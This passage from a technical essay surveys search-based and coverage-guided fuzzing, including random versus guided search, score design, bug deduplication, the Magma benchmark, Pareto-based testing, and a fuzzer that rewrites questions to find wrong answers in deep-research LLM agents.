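When failures are common, a search can save few executions. If one random input in ten fails, random generation needs ten executions on average to find a failure, so no other method can save more than nine. A genetic algorithm usually starts with a generation of random inputs and can't use scores to guide the search until it has run some of them. If 3% of random inputs fail, a first generation of 100 has a 95% chance of containing a failure, so a tester who needs only one would see almost no difference between the two methods. This may also help explain why a random beam in the NSAI-FUZZ study needed only 8% more queries to find its first failure.

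Guidance helps when the tester wants many failures, because the search can make variants of those it has already found. The driving studies counted such variants as failures. Guidance also helps when failures are too rare for the first generation to contain any. Neither condition holds for easy Java classes, where each branch counts only once, however many tests reach it, and random tests can reach most branches within a minute. Harder classes leave more branches for a guided search to find.

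A second difference is how well the score measures closeness to a failure. In a driving simulator, moving a pedestrian slightly usually changes the closest distance slightly, so the score distinguishes near misses from wide ones. Many conditions in Java programs, like the true-or-false test described earlier, give every unsuccessful input the same score. Campos and colleagues say random search can match a genetic algorithm because of these flat stretches in the score.

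The size of the search space also limits how many evaluations a search can save over random order. With only 1,296 combinations, a random order finds the average member of the front after about 650 evaluations and never needs more than 1,296. TESTNAV could therefore save relatively few evaluations, however good the search. Version A of the toy program has billions of possible inputs, so a search could save far more there.

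The toy program also suggests that the score can matter more than the search method. On version A, coverage guidance and greedy search need about the same number of executions. On version B, the byte-by-byte distance reduces the number of executions from billions to about two thousand. A tester with a slow target may therefore gain more from a more informative score than from a different search method, provided the score leads toward failures.

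## Whether the guiding score points toward failures

A guided search saves executions only if inputs with better scores are more likely to lead to a failure. Version B of the toy program doesn't meet this condition because every input gets the same score until the crash, so neither beam search nor evolutionary search can do better on it than random generation.

Shannon's entropy, which Entropic uses to choose among inputs, can measure how much less a run of version B reveals. If an event has a small probability p, a run that may or may not produce it reveals about p × (ln(1/p) + 1) on average:

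```
Version A, one-byte change finds the next letter:   p = 1/1,024           H ≈ 0.0077
Version B, random input causes the crash:           p = 1/4,294,967,296   H ≈ 0.0000000054
```

A run of version A reveals about 1.4 million times as much as a run of version B.

A flat score like this one gives the search no guidance. A misleading score favours inputs that don't lead to a failure over inputs that do. A score can also measure something other than failure, such as how much code ran, and then its usefulness depends on how closely that measure is related to failure.

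### Repairing a flat score

Two remedies for version B, described above, are splitting the comparison into separate branches and recording the compared values to compute a distance. A tool that records the values can also skip the search. Its record shows that the program compared four zero bytes with `BUG!`, so the tool finds four zero bytes in the input and replaces them with `BUG!`, which makes the next run crash.

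Splitting comparisons adds branches throughout the program, most of them unrelated to any bug. The extra branches also make more edges share a cell in AFL's table, which can hide new edges.

A more basic limit is that the compared value has to follow the input in a simple way. Suppose the program scrambles its input with a hash function first:

```
if hash(x) == "BUG!":
    crash()
```

Changing one byte of x changes the whole hash unpredictably. After splitting, a fuzzer can find an input whose hash begins with `B` in about 256 runs, but each mutant of that input gets a new, effectively random hash. The mutant's chance of causing the crash is one in 4.3 billion, the same as for any other input, and this would be true even if the original input had three of the four hash bytes right. The score is no longer flat, but following it doesn't make the fuzzer more likely to find the crash. Copying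 `BUG!` into the input doesn't work either, because the program would hash that too.

The checksum in many file formats, a short value computed from the rest of the file, causes the same difficulty. The tester can switch off the check in a test build or write a generator that fills in the correct checksum. A crash found with the check off counts as a failure of the real program only if it also occurs on a file with a valid checksum.

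A classifier has no comparison to split, but its confidence often provides a graded score, which its label does not. If a service returns only the label, the tester gets no guidance until the label changes, as with version B.

### Signals that did worse than chance

In NSAI-FUZZ, a study of systems that combine a neural network with a reasoning program, Wen and colleagues tested directly whether scores mislead the search. They ran their beam search with each of its five signals alone and compared the results with those from a beam chosen at random. Across nine combinations of task and system, the search found fewer failures with the signal than with random choice in seven of 45 cases.

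The system's uncertainty about the symbols in an image accounts for three of the seven. The table shows the percentage of evaluated inputs that failed in those three cases and in the one where uncertainty worked best:

| Task and system | Random beam | Uncertainty | Boundary pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes, DOLPHIN | 2.1 | 13.3 | 13.2 |
| Sudoku, ISED | 6.6 | 5.4 | 15.8 |
| Sudoku, NASR | 9.6 | 8.5 | 23.0 |
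| Commands, NeSyCoCo | 1.1 | 0.8 | 10.0 |

Uncertainty was the best of the five signals on the first row and worse than chance on the other rows. One possible reason is that a system can be unsure about a symbol that doesn't affect its answer, or confidently misread one that does.

A beam guided by boundary pressure, the margin of the best wrong answer over the right one, beat the random beam in all nine cases. A system that returns its highest-scoring answer fails when this margin rises above zero, so the score identifies the same failures as the oracle and also measures how far away a failure is. Branch distance has the same advantage for a condition in a program.

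A tester can check a score before relying on it by running randomly chosen inputs and counting how often a failing input scores better than a passing one. If that happens about half the time, the score is probably no use for guiding the search. The check needs some failures to start with, so it works for a classifier that fails on 1% of inputs but is impossible for version B.

### Does the fuzzer with the most coverage find the most bugs?

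Code coverage matters for finding bugs because a test can't expose a bug in code that it doesn't run. But running the code may not be enough. For example, the greatest-common-divisor program described earlier crashes only when it divides by zero, so it can perform its division on thousands of inputs without failing.

Böhme, Szekeres and Metzman (2022), in *On the Reliability of Coverage-Based Fuzzer Benchmarking*, measured how well coverage predicts bugs. They ran ten fuzzers on 24 open-source C programs, 20 times each, for 23 hours per run, which took about 13 years of processor time. They chose program versions known to contain relatively many bugs, but the fuzzers found none in seven of the programs. The runs produced 341,595 bug reports, which automatic grouping and then two engineers reduced to 235 distinct bugs.

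They found a very strong correlation between coverage and bugs, but only moderate agreement about which fuzzer was better. These invented results for two fuzzers show how both can be true:

| Hours | Fuzzer P: branches | Fuzzer P: bugs | Fuzzer Q: branches | Fuzzer Q: bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 1 | 650 | 1 |
| 8 | 900 | 3 | 940 | 2 |
| 23 | 1,000 | 5 | 1,050 | 4 |

For each fuzzer, the number of bugs found rises with coverage, so the two are strongly correlated. But fuzzer Q ends with more coverage while fuzzer P finds more bugs, so coverage and bug count rank the two fuzzers differently.

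In the real data, when two fuzzers differed significantly in both coverage and bugs, the one that did better on coverage did worse on bugs in 10% to 15% of programs. Across all ten fuzzers, the agreement between the rankings by coverage and by bugs was 0.38 after one hour and 0.49 after 23 hours, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. Böhme and colleagues found strong agreement only between branch coverage and the number of bugs, and only when the differences in both, not just in coverage, were significant at p ≤ 0.0001. A small lead in coverage, like DARWIN's 1.7% over AFL, therefore gives little reason to expect more bugs.

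That study treated the bug counts as the standard for judging coverage. Madadi, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *In Bugs We Trust?*, asked how reliable the bug counts themselves are. They split a collection of test programs randomly into halves, ranked the fuzzers on each half, and measured how well the two rankings agreed:

```
agreement = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / (n × (n² − 1))
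```

Suppose four fuzzers rank 1, 2, 3, 4 on one half and 2, 1, 4, 3 on the other. Each rank differs by one, so the squared differences sum to 4 and the agreement is 1 − 24/60 = 0.6. Madadi and colleagues averaged this agreement over many random splits. They used the 2022 data, which came from FuzzBench, and new runs of eight fuzzers on Magma, a benchmark whose creators put known bugs back into newer versions of programs.

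| Ranking on one half | Ranking on the other half | FuzzBench | Magma |
|---|---|---|---|
| By coverage | By coverage | strong | strong |
| By bugs | By bugs | weak | moderate |

On FuzzBench, the fuzzers' coverage ranking on one half predicted their bug ranking on the other half better than their bug ranking on the first half did. On Magma, the two predictions were about equally good. Coverage probably predicts this well because bugs are rare. If one fuzzer finds five bugs in a program and another finds four, two more lucky finds by the second would reverse their order, while a few extra branches would hardly affect a coverage difference of thousands.

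Some of the disagreement in the 2022 study therefore probably came from chance in the bug counts. Madadi and colleagues make a good case for using coverage to compare fuzzers, especially when bugs are scarce. But their evidence concerns totals for whole runs, while a fuzzer uses coverage to make thousands of separate decisions about which inputs to keep.

### When an earlier input blocks a better one

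AFL keeps the first input to reach a piece of code and discards later ones that reach nothing new, even if they are closer to a failure. This small program reads two bytes, each with a value from 0 to 255:

```
if x[0] > 99:
    if x[0] + x[1] == 450:
        crash()
```

The second byte can't exceed 255, so the crash requires the first byte to be at least 195. Suppose the fuzzer starts from two zeros, always mutates its newest input, and overwrites one random byte each time. Of the 156 values that pass the first check, only 61 are at least 195. If the first input to pass has a first byte of 200, setting the second byte to 250 causes the crash. With a first byte of 120, the second would have to be 330, which is impossible.

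The fuzzer could make progress by changing 120 to 200. But the new input runs the same code as the old one, so the fuzzer discards it, and it discards every later improvement for the same reason. This happens in 61% of runs, and the fuzzer never finds the crash in those runs, however long it continues. Random generation finds it after 1,074 attempts on average, because 61 of the 65,536 possible inputs fail.

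One remedy is to restart with an empty corpus, which gives the fuzzer another 39% chance of a useful first input. If it restarts every 1,000 executions, it finds the crash after about 2,300 executions on average, which is still twice as long as random generation takes. In a large program, each restart also discards any useful inputs the fuzzer has built up.

Making several changes at once also helps. A mutator that makes exactly two replacements can change both bytes together, and starting from the input with 120, it needs about 2,150 executions on average. Havoc combines changes in this way, so shadowing is rarely as complete in a real fuzzer as in this example.

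Scoring inputs by the distance between their sum and 450 solves the problem more directly. The distance is 330 for the input with a sum of 120 and 250 for the input with a sum of 200. A search that kept inputs for reducing this distance would keep the second one, although it reaches no new code.

### Neuron coverage

For neural networks, neuron coverage takes the place of code coverage. In its simplest form, it counts a unit as covered once some input has pushed its output above a threshold. Here is an invented network with four units and a threshold of 0.5:

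| Image | Outputs of the four units | Network's answer | Coverage so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clear 3 | 0.9, 0.1, 0.7, 0.0 | right | 50% |
| A clear 7 | 0.2, 0.8, 0.6, 0.1 | right | 75% |
| A slanted 3 | 0.6, 0.7, 0.9, 0.2 | wrong | 75% |
| Random noise | 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, 0.8 | no right answer exists | 100% |

A search guided by this coverage would report the slanted 3 as a failure but wouldn't keep it for further mutation, because it activates no new unit. It would keep the noise, whose descendants are likely to be noise too.

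DeepXplore, published in 2017, was among the first tools to use neuron coverage to generate tests. It takes several networks trained for the same task and changes an input so that more units become active and the networks disagree. It uses the disagreement as its oracle. Zhang and colleagues report that DeepXplore revealed thousands of wrong behaviours in driving systems. These results don't show that neuron coverage helped, because the tool also searched directly for disagreement.

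TensorFuzz and DeepHunter, both from 2019, applied AFL's approach to neural networks by keeping a corpus of inputs that produce new internal activity. DeepHunter uses neuron coverage to detect new activity. TensorFuzz combines the outputs of a chosen set of units into one pattern, and counts an input as new if its pattern is far from all those already recorded.

Reaching new lines of code is necessary for finding some bugs, because a program can't fail in a line that never runs. The analogy with neuron coverage is weak here, since a network can misread an image using only units that earlier images have already activated. Arif and colleagues also object that neuron coverage doesn't measure whether the new inputs still resemble the originals. They tested several versions of it as the only search goal on 1,296 combinations of image damage. The best version found between 90% and 99% of the combinations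 they wanted, depending on how they measured resemblance. Another found about half when they used SSIM, although trying every combination would have found them all.

When Wen and colleagues used the scores of these two tools and three similar ones in their beam search, a random beam beat all five in three of the nine cases:

| Task and system | Random beam | Best of the five neural fuzzers |
|---|---|---|
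| Shapes, DOLPHIN | 2.1% | 1.6% |
| Sudoku, ISED | 6.6% | 5.7% |
| Sudoku, DOLPHIN | 1.4% | 0% |

TensorFuzz's score did better than the random beam on average but worse in four cases. Most of its advantage came from handwritten arithmetic, so activity inside a network can be a useful signal on some tasks.

The comparison used adapted versions of TensorFuzz and DeepHunter that kept only eight inputs per round, whereas the original tools keep a growing corpus. The adapted versions also used Wen and colleagues' operators. The results are therefore evidence against these scores as a way of ranking inputs, but weaker evidence about how well the original tools work.

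### What can guide a search on a language-model agent

An agent built on a language model offers few of these signals. Its surrounding code may run much the same way for every question, a tester using a commercial model can't see its internal units, and the oracle checks only whether the final answer is right. But the agent produces a trajectory, a record of its reasoning steps and tool calls, such as web searches.

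In *EMBERS*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) use this record to guide a fuzzer for deep research systems, which break a question into smaller ones, search the web repeatedly and combine what they find into an answer. They test two such systems, WebSailor and WebExplorer, each with two language models and four sets of questions, giving 16 settings.

The starting inputs are questions that the system answered correctly in all three attempts. The mutation operators are nine rewriting rules, which Li and colleagues derived from 384 failed trajectories. In 65.6% of those, the first uncorrected error came while the system was interpreting the question and breaking it up. One rule therefore replaces a name with an indirect description, and another adds true but irrelevant background. Half of the mutations rewrite the question, and the rest rewrite one of the agent's later search requests and let the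 agent continue from there.

A language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, writes each new version and checks its facts on the web. The same model serves as the oracle by comparing the system's answer with a reference answer. EMBERS then decides whether to keep the input:

```
state = (starting question, last rewriting rule used)
if the answer is wrong:
    save x as a failure
else if the trajectory is longer than any earlier one in this state:
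    add x to the corpus
```

The state takes the place of code coverage. With 90 starting questions and nine rules, there are only 810 states, so a search that kept only inputs reaching a new state would soon stop adding to its corpus. The length rule lets a later input enter the corpus even if an earlier one has reached the same state, which reduces the shadowing described above.

EMBERS also chooses an input less often if it has been through many mutations or has already had many turns, partly because long chains of rewriting tend to change a question's meaning. With the published settings, the weight is approximately:

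```
weight = e^(−0.3 × (mutations from the starting question + 0.5 × times chosen))
```

An unused starting question has a weight of 1. An input that is two mutations old and has had four turns has a weight of 0.30, so EMBERS chooses it less than a third as often.

Li and colleagues chose length as a score because wrong answers had taken 19.86 steps on average, compared with 15.19 for right ones. This may be because hard questions both take more steps and produce more errors. EMBERS compares lengths only among versions of the same starting question, where length and errors could be much less closely related.

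EMBERS found 8,340 failing inputs across all settings, running for 24 hours in each. This was 3.21 times as many as DR-Arena, which generates research tasks from live web pages, and 7.87 times as many as RobustAlpacaEval, which paraphrases questions. But EMBERS also ran 3.11 times as many inputs as DR-Arena, so it found only about 3% more failures per input. It found about 1.8 times as many failures per input as RobustAlpacaEval.

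The comparison with DR-Arena is unfair to EMBERS in one respect, because many of DR-Arena's apparent failures were probably reasonable answers to a different question. Human evaluators judged that only 28% of sampled DR-Arena inputs preserved what the original question asked for, compared with 93% for EMBERS.

Li and colleagues also removed parts of EMBERS one at a time in four of the settings. Adding up the results gives:

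| Version | Inputs run | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete EMBERS | 6,790 | 2,506 | 36.9% |
| Keeps every passing input and ignores the weights | 6,640 | 2,391 | 36.0% |
| Chooses evenly among the nine rules | 6,840 | 2,007 | 29.3% |
| Rewrites without web search | 4,559 | 1,808 | 39.7% |

The second row tests the guidance by removing the length rule and the weights. Without them, EMBERS found 4.59% fewer failures, and its failure rate fell by less than one percentage point. Chance could produce a difference that small, although the number of failures fell in all four settings.

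The third row gives another reason for caution. The complete version splits its mutations equally between questions and search requests, while an even choice among the nine rules would make the split about 56 to 44. This small change cut the number of failures by 20%, and by more than half on WebSailor. Li and colleagues attribute the drop to worse allocation of mutations, but the change in the split seems too small to explain it. If the results can vary this much for unknown reasons, a 4.59% difference is weak evidence that the guidance works.

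The choice of rewriting rule made a much larger difference. Adding unrelated words to a search request caused failures in 21% of cases, while making the context of a question less explicit caused them in 66%. This supports the argument for better input generators, but some of the difference may come from invalid tests. Li and colleagues examined faulty inputs and found that 63% had lost information needed to identify the answer. In one, a question about the Eurovision Song Contest, the rule for making context less explicit had replaced the year and score with vague descriptions, so the question no longer had a single answer.

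The evaluators agreed with 88% of the automatic verdicts on EMBERS's inputs. Even a correct verdict may not mean that the rewriting caused the failure, because Li and colleagues ran each new input only once. A question that the system answers correctly 80% of the time has a 51% chance of passing all three initial runs. If rewriting the question made no difference, the system would still get the new version wrong 20% of the time.

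To test trajectory length more directly, a tester could pair passing inputs from the same starting question, one with a long trajectory and one with a short one, and mutate each equally often. If the inputs with long trajectories did not produce more failures, the tester could drop the length rule.

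## How many different failures each method finds, and when to stop

A guided search can return the same bug a thousand times, because it often makes variants of a failing input once it has found one. The 2022 comparison of ten fuzzers described above produced about 1,450 bug reports for each distinct bug. A tester who compares raw counts may therefore pick the method that returns the most duplicates. To count distinct failures, the tester first has to decide which failures are the same.

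### Sorting crashes into bugs

When a program crashes, a debugging tool can list the function that was running, the function that called it, and so on. This list is the call stack. A stack hash turns the top few names into a short code, and a fuzzer that uses it treats crashes with the same code as one bug. Here are three invented crashes:

| Crash | Crashed in | Called by | Which was called by | Real cause |
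|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `copy_bytes` | `read_name` | `read_header` | name too long |
| 2 | `copy_bytes` | `read_name` | `read_footer` | name too long |
| 3 | `copy_bytes` | `read_colours` | `read_header` | colour table too long |

Hashing only the top name gives a count of one bug, and hashing all three names gives three. Hashing the top two gives the right count, but only because of how this program divides its work into functions. In another program, hashing the top two names could merge different bugs or split a single one.

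Some tools compare coverage instead, and count a crash as new if the run used an edge that no earlier crashing run had used. As in the havoc study, this can count one bug several times if the fuzzer reaches it by different routes. *Magma* (Hazimeh, Herrera and Payer, 2020) argues that neither method reliably identifies the cause of a crash, but doesn't measure how often each one is wrong.

Sometimes the mistake isn't on the line that crashed. In one example, a program copies text into a 16-byte buffer and stores the text's length just after the buffer. A text of exactly 16 characters needs a seventeenth byte, a zero that marks its end. The zero overwrites the stored length, changing it from 16 to 0. The program then divides by the length and crashes. The call stack points to the division, but the mistake was copying the text without checking that it fit.

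A developer can check the groups by repairing one bug and rerunning all the saved crashing inputs. Inputs that no longer cause a crash probably triggered that bug. This is more reliable than grouping by hash, but someone has to understand and repair each bug first.

### Known bugs in Magma

Researchers who compare fuzzers can avoid the sorting problem by using programs whose bugs they already know. The first version of Magma put 118 bugs from old reports back into recent versions of seven programs, including libraries that read images, PDF files and database queries. Just before each faulty line, it adds a check called a canary, which records whether the input meets the conditions for the bug. For a division that fails when either of two numbers is zero, the canary looks like this:

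```
record(bug 42, (a == 0) | (b == 0))
x = c / (a * b)
```

The canary has no `if` statement because a new branch would reward a coverage-guided fuzzer for meeting the condition, much as splitting the comparison turned version B of the toy program into version A. After the first bug in a run, Magma ignores all later canaries, so a corrupted length like the one above doesn't count as a second bug.

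Magma distinguishes between reaching a bug, which means running the code that contains it, and triggering it, which means meeting the conditions for it to occur. For example, libpng, an image library, has a bug in which the program multiplies the width of a common type of colour image by 3 and adds 1. If the width is 1,431,655,765, the result is 2³², which wraps round to zero in a 32-bit number, and the program later divides by it. Images with other widths reach the same line without triggering the bug. Magma also measures detection, which means that the fuzzer would notice a triggered bug without the canary's help. No sanitizer would detect another libpng bug, which gives two different values for the size of the same colour table.

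Hazimeh and colleagues ran each of seven fuzzers ten times on each program, for 24 hours per run. Together, the fuzzers reached 74 of the 118 bugs in these programs and triggered 43. No single fuzzer triggered more than 37, so a tester who used only the best one would have missed at least six bugs that the others triggered.

Only 54 of the 118 bugs came with an input proving that they could be triggered. Some of the other 64 may be impossible to trigger in the newer code, and a fuzzer should not be marked down for missing those. *The Impact of Magma* (Hazimeh, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) found that 57 of the 138 bugs in a later version of the benchmark could no longer be added to the programs without new work, because the programs' code had changed. The updated benchmark has 127 bugs in nine programs. In a 24-hour test, AFL++ triggered 40 of them, honggfuzz 28 and LibFuzzer 10, for a total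 of 43 different bugs. This time the best fuzzer missed only three bugs that the others found, so the benefit of running several fuzzers depends on which ones the tester already has.

### Failures with no faulty line

When a developer fixes a line that overflows a buffer, all the inputs that stop crashing count as the same failure. A classifier's mistakes, such as reading a 5 as an 8, can't be grouped this way, because there is no such line to repair and retraining may correct some mistakes while introducing others.

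The simplest substitute is to group failures by output, putting together all the 5s that the classifier labels as 8s. This merges mistakes with different causes, since one 5 may fail because its stroke is too thick and another because its top is missing. It can also count one weakness as two, for example when thick strokes make the classifier label some 5s as 8s and others as 6s.

Grouping by internal activation puts failures together when they produce similar patterns inside the network, as the NSAI-FUZZ study did for failures that shared a starting input and a wrong answer. The tester has to choose how similar the patterns must be. Suppose five failures lie at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10 on a scale of internal activity, and a tool links any two whose distance is within a set limit. A limit of 0.5 gives five groups, a limit of 1 gives two, and a limit of 7 gives one. A tool that reports 11,000 kinds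 of failure could report 500 or 50,000 with another limit. Testers can still use these counts to compare two searches if both use the same limit, but the counts don't show how many separate weaknesses the system has.

### Why a Pareto search crowds its failures together

In *Can Search-Based Testing with Pareto Optimization Effectively Cover Failure-Revealing Test Inputs?*, Sorokin, Safin and Nejati (2024) ask how much of the failing part of the input space a search has visited, instead of grouping failures. They mainly study NSGA-II, an evolutionary search that keeps the best trade-offs between several objectives, and argue that it must leave most of the failing region unexplored.

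For example, the search on the automated parking system described earlier looks for a small clearance between car and pedestrian and a high speed at the closest point. Suppose the car fails if it passes within 0.8 metres at more than 1 metre per second, and that the highest possible speed in metres per second is five times the clearance in metres. Passing at 0.6 metres and 1.5 metres per second is a failure. But passing at 0.4 metres and 2 metres per second is both closer and faster, so the search ranks it higher and moves away from the first scenario.

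On a chart of clearance against speed, the failures fill an area, while the best trade-offs form a line along its edge. In general, with m objectives, the front has at most m − 1 dimensions and the failing region has m. Sorokin and colleagues make the same argument about the inputs that produce these scores, provided no input or objective is redundant. Even a search that finds the entire front therefore covers only a thin slice of the failures.

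The experiments count every failure from every generation, including those the search later discarded, so the totals include failures found on the way to the front.

To measure the result, they first test a regular grid of inputs and record which ones fail. For each of these N known failures, they find the distance d to the nearest failure that the search found, and take the average:

```
CID = (d_1 + d_2 + ... + d_N) / N
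```

Coverage Inverted Distance (CID) is the average distance from each known failure to the nearest failure the search found, so lower is better. Suppose the known failures lie at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on a line. A search that finds a hundred failures, all at 1, has a CID of 2, because the distances are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 and finding the same failure again doesn't reduce them. A search that finds only two failures, at 2 and 4, has a CID of 0.6.

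The grid took 15,625 simulations for the parking system, with 25 values for each of three inputs. For the other system, a classifier of handwritten digits, 1,000 grid points were enough. Sorokin and colleagues compared random testing with NSGA-II, OMOPSO (a particle swarm method for several objectives), and a version of NSGA-II with extra diversity. That version rewards distance from earlier finds and replaces some of its weakest members with random inputs. They ran each search ten times, with 2,000 simulations of the parking system or 1,000 runs of the classifier each time.

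They also tried three definitions of failure for each system, from loose to strict. These are the average CIDs for the parking system:

| Definition of failure | Share of grid that fails | Random | NSGA-II | NSGA-II with diversity | OMOPSO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 3.6% | **0.073** | 0.231 | 0.153 | 0.106 |
| Medium | 0.6% | **0.171** | 0.338 | 0.243 | 0.326 |
| Strict | 0.4% | **0.272** | 0.438 | 0.313 | 0.451 |

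Random testing had the best average in every row. Its lead over NSGA-II was statistically significant under the loose and medium definitions, but its lead over the diverse version was significant only under the loose one. On the digits, random testing was significantly better than all three methods under every definition.

Counting failures would have reversed the ranking. In one run on the parking system under the loose definition, NSGA-II found 429 failures bunched together, while random testing found 89 spread across the failing region.

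NSGA-II also found its first failure sooner, after an average of 1.5 to 4.5 rounds, depending on the definition of failure, compared with 5 to 10 for random testing. Random testing's average of 5 rounds under the loose definition is puzzling, because if each round was 40 simulations, as it was for NSGA-II, random testing should have had about a 77% chance of finding a failure in the first round.

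The case for random testing is strongest in small spaces like these, where failures are common enough for random tests to hit them. If only one input in a million failed, 2,000 random tests would almost certainly find nothing, and a set of failures clustered close together would be better than none. The measure also weights each part of the failing region by its size. A tiny part with its own cause contains few grid points, so a search can miss it and still score well.

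Earlier studies disagreed about whether evolutionary search or random search gives more diverse results. Sorokin and colleagues cite the Apollo study by Ebadi and colleagues, in which a genetic algorithm found more diverse failures than random search, and a lane-keeping study by Humeniuk and colleagues, in which random search produced more diverse tests than NSGA-II. The studies measured diversity differently, and the Apollo study's measure, the average distance between failures, can be misleading. If half the failures are at 0 and half at 10, the average distance is about 5. If they are spread evenly from 0 to 10, it is only about 3.3, although they cover far more of the region.

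### What an archive can repair

Defenders of evolutionary search can reply that this criticism applies to methods that converge on a front, not to those that keep an archive of different kinds of input. MAP-Elites, for example, sorts inputs into cells by kind and keeps the best one in each, so a failure in one cell can't replace a different failure in another.

The results for the diverse version of NSGA-II support part of this reply. This version adds features from DeepJanus, which keeps an archive of earlier finds, and on average they closed 52.1% of the gap between NSGA-II and random testing. But the original objectives still pulled the search toward the Pareto front, and it never significantly beat random testing.

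Sorokin and colleagues left out DeepHyperion, which applies MAP-Elites to digits and driving, because it doesn't use Pareto optimization. Their study therefore doesn't show whether a full archive method would beat random testing on their measure. They do point out a weakness in how DeepHyperion measures its breadth. An empty cell in its map may mean either that no such failure exists or that the search hasn't found it. A map of features such as boldness and slant can also look full when the search has covered only part of the input space, because many different images share a cell.

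A tester with a small space could run archive search and random testing side by side and compare both with a grid. A grid is impossible in a large space, but the tester can still run a modest number of random tests to check whether the guided search has missed a whole region.

### Similar totals, different bugs

*Evolutionary Generative Fuzzing for Differential Testing of the Kotlin Compiler* (Georgescu, Olsthoorn and colleagues, 2024) gives another reason to combine methods. It tested two compilers for Kotlin, the main programming language for Android apps. JetBrains, the company behind Kotlin, was replacing its old compiler, K1, with K2, which has a rewritten front end. The oracle ran both compilers on the same program and flagged cases where one accepted it and the other reported an error or crashed.

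Random search built programs from a grammar, with extra rules to keep them valid. The genetic algorithm started from such programs and evolved them to differ from one another. It described each program by its size and by how often features such as function declarations and assignments appeared in it. It favoured programs that were far from their nearest neighbour in the population, and it recombined two programs by swapping self-contained pieces of code between them.

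Each method had ten sessions of 90 minutes. Random search found 12 bugs and the genetic algorithm 9, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.459). But the two sets had little in common:

| Kind of bug | Random search | Genetic algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| K1 runs out of memory | 10 | 1 |
| K2 can't decide which version of a function to use | 2 | 0 |
| K2 accepts two functions that conflict | 0 | 8 |

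The 21 bugs in the table fall into only three kinds. Georgescu and colleagues didn't report the first kind, memory failures that affected only K1, because they were already fixed in K2. The developers decided that the second kind was an expected change in behaviour, and they planned to fix the third, which only the genetic algorithm had found.

In that bug, a program defines two functions called `p` inside another function, one returning a character and the other a number. K1 correctly rejects the program, but K2 accepts it without a warning and always uses the first definition.

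Random search could not have found this bug, however long it ran, because its generator never gave two functions the same name. Recombination occasionally produced duplicate names by combining functions from different programs. The search for diversity may have contributed little to finding the bug, since a random method that also combined parts of two programs, or a generator that sometimes reused names deliberately, might have found it too.

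This is a good reason to run both methods, because they missed different kinds of failure. Doubling the time for random search would have found more memory failures but still no conflicting functions. The same reasoning favours adding a second generator or set of operators over adding a second search rule that uses the existing ones.

Hazimeh and colleagues saw a similar effect when they extended their test to seven days. Honggfuzz triggered bugs faster in the first 24 hours, but MOPT triggered 11 more after that, none of which honggfuzz triggered.

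### The chance that the next input shows something new

Sooner or later a tester has to stop. For random testing, statistics offers a simple guide, the Good-Turing estimate, named after I. J. Good and Alan Turing. Sort the results of n independent runs into kinds of behaviour, such as the different paths through a program, and let f1 be the number of behaviours that occurred exactly once. Then:

```
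chance that the next run shows a new behaviour ≈ f1 / n
```

If 50 behaviours have each occurred exactly once in a million runs, the estimated chance that the next run shows a new behaviour is 50/1,000,000, or 1 in 20,000. The tester can therefore expect to wait about 20,000 runs for something new. At 10,000 runs a second, that takes two seconds, so it makes sense to continue. If each run takes two seconds, the wait is about 11 hours.

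To see why the formula works, pick one of the n runs at random and set it aside. The chance that no other run showed the same behaviour is exactly f1/n, because f1 of the runs are the only ones of their kind. The run set aside came from the same generator as all the others, so it can stand in for a fresh run made after the other n − 1. The same reasoning in symbols, with p_i as the chance that a run shows behaviour i, is:

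```
average of f1                  = sum of  n × p_i × (1 − p_i)^(n−1)
chance that the nth run is new = sum of      p_i × (1 − p_i)^(n−1)
```

The second line is the first divided by n. The tester doesn't need to know any of the p_i, or even how many behaviours exist.

Most new behaviours are harmless. If the tester counts each kind of failure as a separate behaviour, the chance of a new kind of failure can't be higher than the chance of a new behaviour. But the estimate doesn't show how many kinds remain. A chance of 5 in 100,000 could come from 50,000 unseen behaviours that each occur once in a billion runs, or from far fewer, more common ones.

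Mistakes in grouping failures affect the estimate. If a stack hash splits one bug into many, f1 is too high and the tester continues for too long. If it merges different bugs, the tester may stop too early. When f1 is zero, the estimate is also zero, but under the 3/n bound any particular unseen failure could still have a probability of up to 3/n.

### Why the estimate fails for a guided search

The argument depends on every run coming from the same generator. A guided search changes what it generates after each discovery, so its past runs aren't representative of its next one.

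In version A of the toy program, a coverage-guided fuzzer keeps the first input that begins with `B` and starts mutating it. About three quarters of the mutants still begin with `B`, so that behaviour occurs again within a few runs. No behaviour has then occurred exactly once, and the estimate drops to zero. But the chance of finding `U` on the next run is 1 in 1,024, so a tester who trusted the estimate would stop with three letters left to find.

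The estimate can also be too high. If a fuzzer finds 50 rare behaviours in its first hour and then gets stuck generating inputs that the program immediately rejects, those 50 keep the estimate above zero even if the fuzzer's current mutants can't reach anything new.

One solution is to reserve part of the budget for independent random runs and calculate the estimate from those alone. That estimate predicts what random testing would find next, but is of little use for predicting what the guided search would find. For the guided search, the tester can only track the time since its last new failure, and MOPT's late discoveries show that bugs can remain after a period without new finds.

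### Why each further bug costs more

Suppose a program has one bug that a random run triggers with a chance of 1 in 1,000, another at 1 in 10,000, a third at 1 in 100,000, and so on. Each new bug then takes about ten times as many runs as the one before. At 10,000 runs a second, these are the average waits:

| Chance per run | Average time to find the bug |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 seconds |
| 1 in 1 million | 100 seconds |
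| 1 in 1 billion | 28 hours |
| 1 in 10 billion | 12 days |
| 1 in 100 billion | 116 days |

Ten times as many machines would find the same bugs in a tenth of the time, but if they ran for the full time, they would find only about one more. To keep finding new bugs at a steady rate, the tester has to increase the number of machines exponentially.

This follows from the assumption that the bugs' chances of being found in a single run are spread over many powers of ten. If every bug had a one-in-a-million chance per run, three million runs would find about 95% of them, and the tester could then stop. The Magma results look more like a wide spread of chances. All seven fuzzers consistently found the same 17 bugs within 24 hours, while 19 of the 43 triggered bugs took more than 20 hours on average.

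Guided search has the same problem, but it changes which bugs are rare. Each random input has a one in 4.3 billion chance of triggering the crash in version A, while a coverage-guided fuzzer finds it in a few thousand runs. Once the easy bugs have been found, a new generator, a different score or another method may therefore reach bugs that would otherwise take ten times as many machines to find.

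### Rare outputs of a language model

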